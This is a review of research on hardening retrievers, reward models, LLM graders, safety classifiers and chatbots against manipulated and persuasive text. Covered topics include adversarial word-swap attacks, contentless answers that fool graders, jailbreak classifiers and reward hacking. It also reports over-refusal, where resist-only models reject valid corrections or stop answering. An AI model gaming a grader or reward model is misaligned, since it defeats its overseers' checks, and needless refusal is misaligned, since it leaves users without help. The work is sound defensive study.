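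Most of their tests used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One challenge dataset added an irrelevant phrase with a negation to the second sentence. Fine-tuning a model called ESIM on 100 of these examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data, closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge accuracy (Outcome 1). Spelling errors remained difficult after fine-tuning (Outcome 2), even for a version of ESIM that read individual characters.

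On questions about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but ESIM's accuracy on the original test fell substantially (Outcome 3). ESIM had probably not learned arithmetic. About 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label, so a few simple rules were enough to score above 80%.

The method is uninformative if nearly all the challenge items have the same label, because the model can learn to always give that label. This resembles the case in the worked example where every rhetorical text was a violation.

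The outcome also depends on the model. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied the method to sentences where "not" reverses an inference. For example, if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but the reverse doesn't follow. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 2% to 90% on these sentences and left its accuracy on the original test almost unchanged. ESIM, another model, improved from 39% to 96%, but its accuracy on the original test fell from 88% to 57%. The same examples led to Outcome 1 in BERT and Outcome 3 in ESIM. Both models had learned something more general than the training examples, because the negation test used different word pairs.

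Other researchers have used the method as a treatment, as *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) does for question answering. Side effects matter more in this use. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested reasoning about tables and found that fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved performance on difficult altered items but reduced it on the original tests.

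In all this work, the small dose is a small number of examples. The challenge items used for fine-tuning are normally as difficult as those in the test, so even Outcome 1 does not show that weak examples protect against strong ones. To test this for persuasion, researchers could fine-tune a classifier on mild rewrites and measure its accuracy on plain texts, new mild rewrites and strong rewrites. If accuracy improved on the mild rewrites but not on the strong ones, the classifier would have adapted only to the strength of persuasion it was trained on.

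## Training classifiers and scoring models on manipulated text

Training changes the model itself, unlike a message in the prompt. Tamber and colleagues tested whether training text models on weak examples, each altered in one step with little searching, protects them against searches of up to 512 steps. The alterations were word swaps, typos and inserted text rather than rhetoric, so the results are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

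### Scoring models and one-step training

All the models in this experiment score texts. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, like the search stage of a fact-checking system. A reranker reads the query together with each top result and puts the results in a better order. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. The retriever had 110 million parameters, the reranker 600 million and the main reward model three billion, all small by current standards.

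With scores, researchers can define an error without deciding what counts as harmful or manipulative. The passages in the test collections were already labeled relevant or irrelevant, and the answers preferred or rejected. Most attacks on the retriever and reranker counted as successful if an altered irrelevant passage ranked first. Most attacks on the reward model counted as successful if an altered version of a rejected answer outscored the preferred one.

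Three of the attacks edited a text step by step. One introduced typos and shuffled, repeated or deleted words. Another used the model's gradients to choose word swaps that would raise the score, which requires access to the parameters. The third swapped in words that a language model predicted were likely in context, which left the text more readable than the other two. Each of the three scored up to 256 variants per step. Two other attacks inserted text. One added an unrelated sentence, and the other, used against retrievers and rerankers, added the query. An inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised the score of a good text by any amount.

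During training, the researchers altered each text once and added a penalty whenever the altered version scored higher than the original. They trained separate models on typos and shuffles, on gradient-guided swaps, and on inserted text. A fourth method slightly shifted the numbers that represent words inside the model, much as image researchers shift pixels. A fifth trained the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. None of the models were trained on plausible swaps, so the researchers used these swaps to test whether protection extended to a new kind of alteration.

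Tamber and colleagues trained each kind of model at low, medium and high strength. For most methods, strength meant the weight of the penalty for errors on altered texts, so a stronger setting did not make the alterations more extreme. The exception was shifting the model's internal numbers, where strength meant the size of the shift.

### Which training protected against which attack

The table shows results for the reward models after training at medium strength. For the three editing attacks, each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. The last column shows how often the model picked the preferred answer on two ordinary tests.

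| Training | Typos and shuffles | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered texts | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Typos and shuffles | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Shifted internal numbers | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
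| Inserted text | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The model in the top row was trained on the same ordinary data without the alterations, so it is close to a matched control. Training on one-step examples gave some protection against long searches. Training on typos and shuffles cut the search attack's success rate from 93% to 67% at medium strength and to 30% at high strength.

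Training on typos also protected against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa. Protection carried over less to plausible swaps, which needed more steps but still succeeded at least 96% of the time at medium strength. Training on gradient-guided swaps at high strength worked best against plausible swaps, but 90% of those attacks still succeeded. If persuasive rewrites resemble plausible swaps more than typos, training on crude alterations would slow attackers down but rarely stop them.

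Training on edits did not reliably protect models against inserted text. For rerankers, inserted sentences succeeded 21% of the time before adversarial training, 23% after medium-strength training on typos, and 29% after low-strength training on typos. Training on inserted text reduced the success rate to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits, as the average number of gradient-guided swaps needed fell from 62 to 52. Training reward models on inserted text, however, also protected them somewhat against edits.

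A persuasive rewrite usually replaces some words and adds others. Training a classifier on one of these changes may not protect it against the other, let alone against both combined with an appeal to fear.

Training on paraphrases gave little protection to any of the three kinds of model. Like a persuasive rewrite, a paraphrase rewords the whole text and keeps the meaning. But the researchers asked for paraphrases that preserved the tone, so the models were not trained to ignore changes of tone, as they would need to do with a persuasive rewrite.

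### What combined training added

The combined method, which used typos, gradient-guided swaps, shifted numbers and inserted text together, usually gave the broadest protection. With it, the reward model became about as resistant to inserted sentences as the one trained only on insertions, and more resistant to each kind of edit than any model with a single type of training at medium strength.

A model trained on one type of attack sometimes resisted that attack better than a model trained on several. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 88% of the time against the reranker trained on them, compared with 95% against the combined reranker. Training on a single method at higher strength could also work better than combining methods. Typo attacks succeeded 30% of the time and gradient-guided attacks 42% of the time against the reward model trained on gradient-guided swaps at high strength. Both rates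 were well below the combined model's at medium strength. However, inserted sentences still raised the high-strength model's scores 1% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the combined model.

Retrievers remained the easiest to fool. Even after combined training, both kinds of word-swap attack eventually succeeded every time. Gradient-guided attacks needed 24 steps on average instead of 16, a modest gain if the attacker can run hundreds. Inserted sentences succeeded 10% of the time, down from 31%.

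The size of the search again greatly affected the apparent result. High-strength training on typos cut the retriever's failure rate from 72% to 9% when the search had 128 steps and fewer variants per step, but only from nearly 100% to 78% with the full search.

Larger models and more ordinary training data do not reliably replace this kind of training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three published reward models from the Skywork series, with one, three and eight billion parameters, which had been trained on 26 million pairs of answers. Typo attacks succeeded about 85% of the time against the smallest and largest models and 57% of the time against the middle one. Inserted sentences raised the largest model's scores in 2% of tests, and the other two models' scores less often.

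### Effects on ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training often makes an image classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The text models mostly avoided this loss. After combined training, the retriever's average score for ranking quality rose from 57.0 to 57.7 out of 100, and the reranker's rose from 61.5 to 62.4. The three-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, while an eight-billion-parameter version's rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. The researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

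Some of the gains were on fact-checking material. After combined training, the retriever's score rose from 31.3 to 35.4 on Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change, and by one point on FEVER. These scores measure how well the retriever finds evidence for plainly worded claims, so they don't show how it would handle the vague rewrites that made evidence harder to find in Leite and colleagues' tests.

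An average can also hide a serious loss on one kind of query. When the researchers shifted the retriever's internal numbers by the largest amount, its average score rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, fell from 51.6 to 42.5.

### Using the reward models to train a chatbot

A chatbot in training can expose weaknesses in its reward model much as an attacker would, because the chatbot learns whatever raises its score. Learning to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers is called reward hacking.

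Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with three and eight billion parameters, using either ordinary reward models or ones given combined adversarial training. Those trained with the second kind changed less from their starting point. That is consistent with less reward hacking, though a chatbot could also change less because it learned less.

The researchers therefore had another language model compare the chatbots' answers. It rated the eight-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the high-strength reward model better in 46.5% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model better in 42.5%; the rest were ties. With a heavier penalty for change from the starting point, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The medium-strength reward model gave similar results.

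These advantages are small but statistically significant. Better accuracy on standard tests probably doesn't explain all of them, because the high-strength reward model scored only 67.1%, against 66.9% for the ordinary one. A more serious doubt is that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, may favour polished writing, since it is itself a grader. The researchers reduced one known bias by showing it each pair of answers in both orders. Human ratings would be better evidence that the chatbots had become more useful instead of more appealing to graders.

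### Graders trained on truncated answers

Language-model graders sometimes accept an answer that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained graders to reject such answers. Each grader receives a question, a correct reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Developers can use these decisions as rewards to train another model.

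The researchers started with 160,000 examples that a larger language model had already graded. They selected 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o mini write a worked answer to each question, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually restates the problem without solving it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "no", added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned two graders, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, on the combined set.

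They tested the graders with ten contentless answers on five collections of questions. None of the ten appeared in the added training examples, which were all truncated sentences, and some were blank or nearly blank. The table gives the share of contentless answers each grader accepted and its accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a test of ordinary grading.

| Grader | Training | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Ordinary accuracy |
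|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No training as a grader | 12.6% | 31.0% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | Original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | Original examples and 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | Same examples, larger starting model | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86.8% |

GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of contentless answers on average and 53.6% in its worst case, which is the combination of contentless answer and question collection with the highest acceptance rate. This worst case did not come from an adaptive search.

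Multi-sub RM is nearly a matched control for Master-RM-7B. Both started from the same model and trained on the same original examples, though Master-RM-7B had 12.5% more training examples overall. Ordinary grading practice accounted for most of the improvement, lowering acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the truncated answers accounted for the rest. Almost all of that further improvement came from one collection of open-ended questions, where acceptance fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Multi-sub RM already accepted almost nothing on the other four collections.

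A grader could pass this test by answering "yes" less often. Master-RM-7B apparently didn't do this much. Its agreement with human graders was almost the same as the control's, and its accuracy fell by about half a point on the standard version of VerifyBench but rose by almost two points on the hard version. However, the added examples were all short and labeled "no", so the model may have learned to treat short answers as wrong. Testing it on very short correct answers, such as bare numbers, would show whether it did.

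Encouragingly, the protection extended from truncated sentences to other answers without content, but this may be easier to achieve than protection against persuasion. A grader can reject a blank answer by checking whether it contains a solution, but to reject a persuasive wrong answer, it has to find the mistake.

### Defences that leave the grader unchanged

Retraining takes data and access to the model, so developers who use a commercial grader often try to protect it without changing its parameters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared eight such defences with a test system called RobustJudge. The comparison used translations in six language directions, and attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence.

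| Defence | What it does | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest use preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Applies the same check to short stretches of text | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | Asks another model whether the answer is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | Splits words into different fragments before grading | 16.8% | 29.7% |
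| Delimiters | Marks where the answer starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | Repeats the grading task after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Added instructions | Tells the grader to beware of manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | Separates instructions from the answer by a fixed format | 59.8% | 84.1% |

For the filters and the detector, the last column is the share of honest answers that got through. For the other defences, it measures how well the grades of honest answers held up. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but every defence that stopped many attacks also did a lot of damage to honest grading. The language-model detector had the best balance on Li and colleagues' combined measure, yet it blocked a third of honest answers. The results also varied considerably between language directions.

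Delimiters, repeated tasks and added instructions stopped few attacks, though they barely affected honest grading. The small increases in attack success may well be noise. The weak protection is consistent with the modest effects of warnings on mathematics graders, but the attacks were different. Many attacks in RobustJudge hide instructions to the grader in an answer, and others come from automated searches. A perplexity filter can catch strange strings of characters but would probably miss a fluent appeal to authority, because a language model would assign it a high probability.

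Li and colleagues also searched for a better grading prompt. The resulting prompt instructs the grader to write its own answer before comparing two candidates. With Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, replacing the original prompt with this one lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 15% to 4%. But with OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, it raised the average from 2% to 6%. A prompt that protects one grader may not protect another, so developers need to test the specific combination of prompt and grader they plan to use.

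Zhao and colleagues found similar inconsistency when they changed how their graders reached a verdict. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts reduced the share of contentless answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted from 67% to 51%, but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question and leaving only the two answers to compare cut the larger model's acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic problems. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions, where a grader often needs to see the question to judge the answers at all.

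Training a model to grade is not a general defence either. RobustJudge found that attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time on average against models trained specifically as graders, and 75.6% of the time against general-purpose models. Attacks also raised the scores given by the specialised graders about twice as much, after allowing for changes in the answer's quality. By contrast, ordinary grading practice greatly helped Multi-sub RM, most likely because the task and attack were different. Multi-sub RM learned to compare answers with a reference, and the attack answers contained nothing to compare, which made them an easy case for that skill.

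The RobustJudge comparison also can't isolate the effect of training, because the specialised and general-purpose graders were not matched pairs. Li and colleagues didn't test the filters against adaptive attackers, so the figures in the table may overstate how well the filters work.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks at Anthropic

The largest published efforts to train classifiers on synthetic attacks come from the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that check both users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, and block help with making weapons, such as chemical ones. These classifiers target jailbreaks rather than persuasive rewrites, but the training problem is similar because an attacker changes the form of a harmful request and the classifier must still give it the same label.

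The developers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. In the published example, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining school chemistry is permitted. A language model generates requests and replies in each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase this material and apply known jailbreak techniques to it, without changing its meaning. Another language model writes new attacks. Finally, the developers add a large pool of harmless texts and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

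The permitted categories serve the same purpose as honest emotional texts in training against persuasion. Sharma and colleagues call them essential for limiting false refusals.

In automated tests, a chatbot with the classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts excluded from training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running them required 23.7% more computation.

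People also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. No one found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, which these attacks did not test.

A successor system reduced false alarms further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a "shadow" deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people, no single method obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, expert testers defeated an intermediate version, and the researchers stress that no defence is perfectly robust.

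Most of the described changes are to the system's design rather than its training examples. The new classifiers evaluate a reply together with the request that led to it. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only the exchanges that the first one flags. In the final version, the first classifier reads the chatbot's internal activity, which adds little computation because the chatbot has already produced it. These changes cut computation to about a fortieth of what the researchers' first design for reading requests and replies together required.

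The test of that first design helps separate the effect of context from that of training, because the design and the older system used synthetic training data made in the same way. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older system and two in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be chance. They found five in 569,000 attempts against a later two-stage version, compared with almost eleven at the old rate. The researchers had changed the questions and rewards by then, but the combined results suggest that access to the whole exchange helps.

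A content classifier that judges persuasive text might benefit in the same way. It can't tell whether an urgent message is honest without knowing whether there is an emergency, and more training examples about urgency won't supply that fact.

The 95% figure compares a chatbot with classifiers to one without, so it includes the effect of training on plainly worded harmful requests and doesn't show how much the synthetic attacks contributed.

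### Whether mild examples protect against strong persuasion

None of these five papers compares training on mild persuasion with training on strong persuasion. Zhao and colleagues used only one kind of truncated answer. Anthropic's researchers mixed many kinds of attack and did not report results by how strong the training examples were. Li and colleagues did no adversarial training of their own.

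Tamber and colleagues trained models while shifting the numbers inside them by three different amounts, each four times the previous one. For retrievers, the average number of steps in a typo attack rose from 63 without this training to 65, 80 and 124 as the shift grew. For rerankers, it rose from 122 to 134, 168 and 213. Larger shifts therefore protected these models better, and the smallest did little. Reward models showed no such trend, averaging 161, 148 and 168 steps, compared with 98 without the training.

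These results come from shifts in numbers, which have no rhetorical strength, so they don't show how much flattery or fear a training example should contain. They are, however, a reason not to assume that a small amount is enough. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a classifier on mild rewrites of a set of claims and another on strong rewrites of the same claims, then attack both with new strong rewrites.

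## Fine-tuning language models to reject persuasive falsehoods

Three research groups have fine-tuned chatbots on falsehoods written in ordinary prose, which are closer to real propaganda than typos or truncated answers. They paired each falsehood with the response the model should give, then tested the model on new falsehoods. All three groups report large gains for at least some models. The size of the gain depends on the baseline and on whether the test included anything the model should accept. All the models they trained date from 2023 or 2024.

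### Labelled false claims

Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers (their appendix gives 1,847). They paired each claim with a correction and mixed these pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They then fine-tuned four models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters.

The table shows how many of 200 new false claims each model rejected, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions.

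| Model | Rejected, before | Rejected, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 41.5% | 68.0% | 38.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 74.5% | 35.1% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.5% | 79.0% | 42.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 82.5% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| Average | 45.8% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 52.5% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only half a point on average. With 200 claims, the margin of error on each rejection rate is about six or seven points, so random variation in which claims were chosen can't explain a 30-point gain. Oddly, three of the four models gained exactly 63 claims each, although they started from different levels.

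Raza and colleagues name over-refusal as a risk but do not report how often the trained models rejected true claims. This is a serious omission, because a model that rejected every claim would score 100% on their test. A model could even have learned from the training data to reject anything that looked like a claim for checking, because all the fact-checked claims in the data were false and the truthful material consisted of questions and answers. The other two tests might not reveal this, because TruthfulQA rewards doubt about popular beliefs and MMLU requires a model to choose between answers.

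The experiment also lacks a matched control, meaning a model fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone. The researchers varied the share of false claims for Mistral-7B, but the 0% row in their results is the model without this fine-tuning.

| Share of false claims | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untrained) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
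| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Fine-tuning data with 2% labelled falsehoods produced more than half the rejection gain of data with 5%. Between 10% and 20%, rejection rose slightly, TruthfulQA scores stopped improving and MMLU scores fell by almost two points. A model that was simply becoming more likely to answer "false" could produce this pattern, though the drop in TruthfulQA amounts to only about three questions. The researchers varied only the number of falsehoods and didn't weaken any of them, so the results can't show whether training on less persuasive falsehoods protects against more persuasive ones.

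To test whether the protection extended to new topics, the researchers trained a model on health claims only. It rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. They suggest that the model had learned which claims are false and also how people write misinformation, such as with hedged assertions, invented citations and questions that presuppose something untrue.

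That may be right, but a general habit of rejecting claims would also carry over to new topics. The researchers also don't give rejection rates by topic before training, so political claims may have been harder to judge from the start. Testing the model on true claims written in the same style would help separate these explanations. It would also show whether learning the patterns has a drawback, since a model that treats "some experts believe" as a sign of falsehood will wrongly reject accurate reports of what some experts believe.

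### Arguments that had already worked

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examined what happens when someone argues repeatedly for a false claim, which nobody did in that test. The researchers asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a piece of text was hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. For hate speech, this shows that GPT-4o had a firm opinion, but the answer may still be open to dispute.

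Each model then received up to four messages supporting the wrong answer. Some used logic, some appealed to a source's credibility or to emotion, and some just repeated the claim. In other versions, the message came from a supposed authority or member of the model's own group, was more polite, or included statistics. In still others, a standing instruction gave the model low self-esteem or a confirmation bias.

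Huang and colleagues measured resistance by asking the original question again after each persuasive message, in a separate prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no", and recording which word the model gave the higher probability. They used this check instead of the chatbot's replies because a chatbot may reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer. They left the check out of the conversation history so that it wouldn't influence later turns. The chatbot works somewhat like a content classifier in this check, since only its label is recorded. Robustness is the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct through all four messages.

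Without the extra tactics, robustness averaged 72% for GPT-4o-mini and 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, which usually gave in by the second message. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen 2.5-7B averaged 49%, while the version with ten times as many parameters averaged 33%. Robustness was lowest on medical questions, averaging 18% across the models, compared with 44% for general facts and 38% for hate speech.

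Psychological research had suggested that people resist persuasion better when they reflect on how sure they are, so Huang and colleagues asked the models to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. On average, this lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. One of the largest drops was for Qwen 2.5-7B on hate speech, from 61% to 5%. But Mistral 7B's robustness rose from 9% to 45% on general facts and from 5% to 28% on medicine.

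The researchers suggest that stating a confidence score may bring out uncertainty that would otherwise have had no effect, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer stable. Their result seems to conflict with that of Kanaan and colleagues, whose assistants took fewer harmful actions after rating a notice's credibility. However, the credibility rating directed attention to the message, whereas a confidence score directs it to the model's own answer. A developer who wants a model to reflect before judging should test the exact question, because two questions that sound equally sensible may have opposite effects.

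### Training on a model's own failures

For the fine-tuning experiment, Huang and colleagues gathered cases in which a model first gave the right answer and then abandoned it. They used 400 of each model's failures for training and 100 for testing, and confirmed that no question appeared in both sets. Each training example paired a question and a false argument with a target response that gave the right answer, named the tactic and explained that rhetoric doesn't change the facts, much as technique-based inoculation does for people.

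The baselines for the trained models were untrained models, with and without an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows robustness averaged over subjects and tactics.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning | No defence, confidence asked | Instruction, confidence asked | Fine-tuning, confidence asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 46.0% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
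| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 27.2% | 71.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 21.6% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 19.4% | 20.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 34.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 30.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% robustness after training is the most impressive result, but the instruction alone had already brought it to 95.0%. For Mistral 7B, training added seven points to what the instruction achieved. Without confidence scores, both Llama models stayed below 14% after training, and the instruction protected them better. With confidence scores, the instruction worked better than fine-tuning for four of the six models. The figures for Qwen 2.5-72B are less certain than the rest, because the paper's tables give values from 63% to 71% for its robustness after training.

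Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. For the other models, they used a method that needs less compute and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. This difference could explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead, but not all of the uneven results, since the same method worked well for Mistral and hardly at all for Llama. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training may have mattered, or that 400 examples were too few.

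The robustness measure excludes questions that a model gets wrong before any persuasion. The models had answered all the test questions correctly when the researchers collected them, but after training, GPT-4o-mini's initial answer was right on only 94% and Mistral's on 92%. Across all the test questions, GPT-4o-mini was right from start to finish on roughly 93% and Mistral on roughly 73%.

A more basic problem is that every argument in the experiment was false, in both training and testing. On a yes-or-no question, a model can score 100% by always giving the opposite of the answer the argument supports. GPT-4o-mini may have learned something better than that, but the test can't show whether it did. The test questions were new, but the tactics and the model that wrote the arguments were the same as in training. A better test would include new tactics and arguments that correct a model's mistakes.

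### False notices and genuine requests

Kanaan and colleagues included legitimate material in both training and testing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two of the assistants from their study of false notices and simulated tools. The training set had 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The target for every false notice was to take no action and reply with the same sentence of refusal, while the target for genuine notices was the requested action. The matched control was trained only on genuine notices. Rates for the control and the defended model are averages over three training runs.

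The researchers tested the models on 204 real attacks adapted to the simulated tools, about half from fact-checking archives and half from scam text messages. Language models had written the false notices used in training, so these attacks came from a new source. The test also included 203 genuine requests. In the table, "rating" means that the researchers first asked the assistant how credible the message was.

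| Model and test | Harmful actions: untrained | Control | Defended | Legitimate actions: untrained | Control | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

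The apparent benefit depends on the baseline. With the rating question, the defended Llama took harmful actions 70 percentage points less often than the control but only 50 points less often than the untrained model. Training on genuine notices alone had made the control more likely to act, so part of the 70-point difference comes from removing a danger that fine-tuning had introduced.

The 50-point difference is relevant to a developer who is considering fine-tuning only as a defence. The 70-point difference is more relevant to one who must fine-tune an assistant to use certain tools anyway, because without false notices in the training data the assistant would resemble the control. Neither comparison shows that the content of the false notices mattered, because the control received no practice in declining anything. Another control, trained to decline requests for an unrelated reason such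 as missing details, would help show how much of the benefit came from recognising deception.

The training made the models more selective, which the forewarning had not clearly done. If we again count each action as a verdict that the notice is genuine, training raised d′ with the rating question from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Without the rating question, d′ rose from 0.5 to 1.9 for Llama and from 0.4 to 2.5 for Gemma. These figures are rough, especially where nearly every request succeeded, but all four increases are large.

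The rating question greatly affected the defended models, although their training hadn't included it. It cut the defended Gemma's harmful actions from 44% to 16%, but also cut its legitimate actions from 99% to 84%. By the same measure, Gemma distinguished harmful from legitimate actions slightly better without the question, so the question seems to have increased its caution more than its judgement. For Llama, the question prevented many harmful actions with little loss of legitimate ones.

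Without the question, however, Llama's protection varied so much between training runs that the 95% interval for the difference from the control ran from 62 points fewer harmful actions to 8 points more.

Adding a prebunk to the defended models reduced harmful actions further, to 13% for Llama and 7% for Gemma with the rating question. However, legitimate actions fell to 76% and 72%, and the researchers advise against the combination.

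The genuine notices may also have been too easy to recognise. In the pair about financial aid and the volunteer fair, for example, only the false notice sets a deadline and threatens a loss. If most training pairs were like this, a model could learn to refuse anything urgent that involves money. A test with genuine fee deadlines and real emergency closures would show whether a model had learned this. The researchers tested only two models, gave them the same tools in training and testing, and did not check whether the training had harmed their other abilities.

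### The cost of stubbornness

A model that resists every argument also rejects valid corrections. This is irritating in a chatbot and can be a serious fault in a content classifier. A fact-checking system should change its verdict when good evidence contradicts its first guess, and a moderation system should do so when an appeal supplies missing context.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) measured this downside by training some models to resist persuasion, some to accept it, and others to do whichever led to the right answer. They called the last method persuasion-balanced training.

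To produce the training data, they had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn the speaker wrote several alternative replies, following different instructions, for example to argue from emotion or to be hard to convince. The debate therefore branched into a tree. The researchers scored each reply by this rule:

score of a reply = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the sum of the scores of the replies that follow it

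A reply that only disagrees can earn a high score if it leads the debate back to the right answer. The researchers then compared alternative replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. Cases where resistance was right outnumbered those where it was wrong, so for balanced training they discarded some of the former.

In half of the test dialogues, a model held the right answer while its partner argued for a wrong one, and in the other half the positions were reversed. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer in each half.

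| Training | Mistral-7B, kept right answer | Mistral-7B, accepted correction | Llama-3.1-8B, kept right answer | Llama-3.1-8B, accepted correction | Llama-3.1-70B, kept right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Accept only | 21% | 63% | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Resist only | 65% | 22% | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
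| Balanced | 53% | 59% | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Resist-only training cut the acceptance of corrections to between 14% and 22%. A test containing only misinformation would not have shown this. On one such test, the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama adopted false answers 61% of the time, the balanced version 23% and the resist-only version 15%, so the resist-only model looked best. But some resist-only training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.

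Raza et al. and Huang et al. tested their models only on falsehoods and trained them on no examples in which a persuasive message was right, so much of the resistance they measured could be stubbornness. The genuine requests used by Kanaan et al. guard against general refusal, but they do not test whether a model would abandon a mistaken refusal when given proof.

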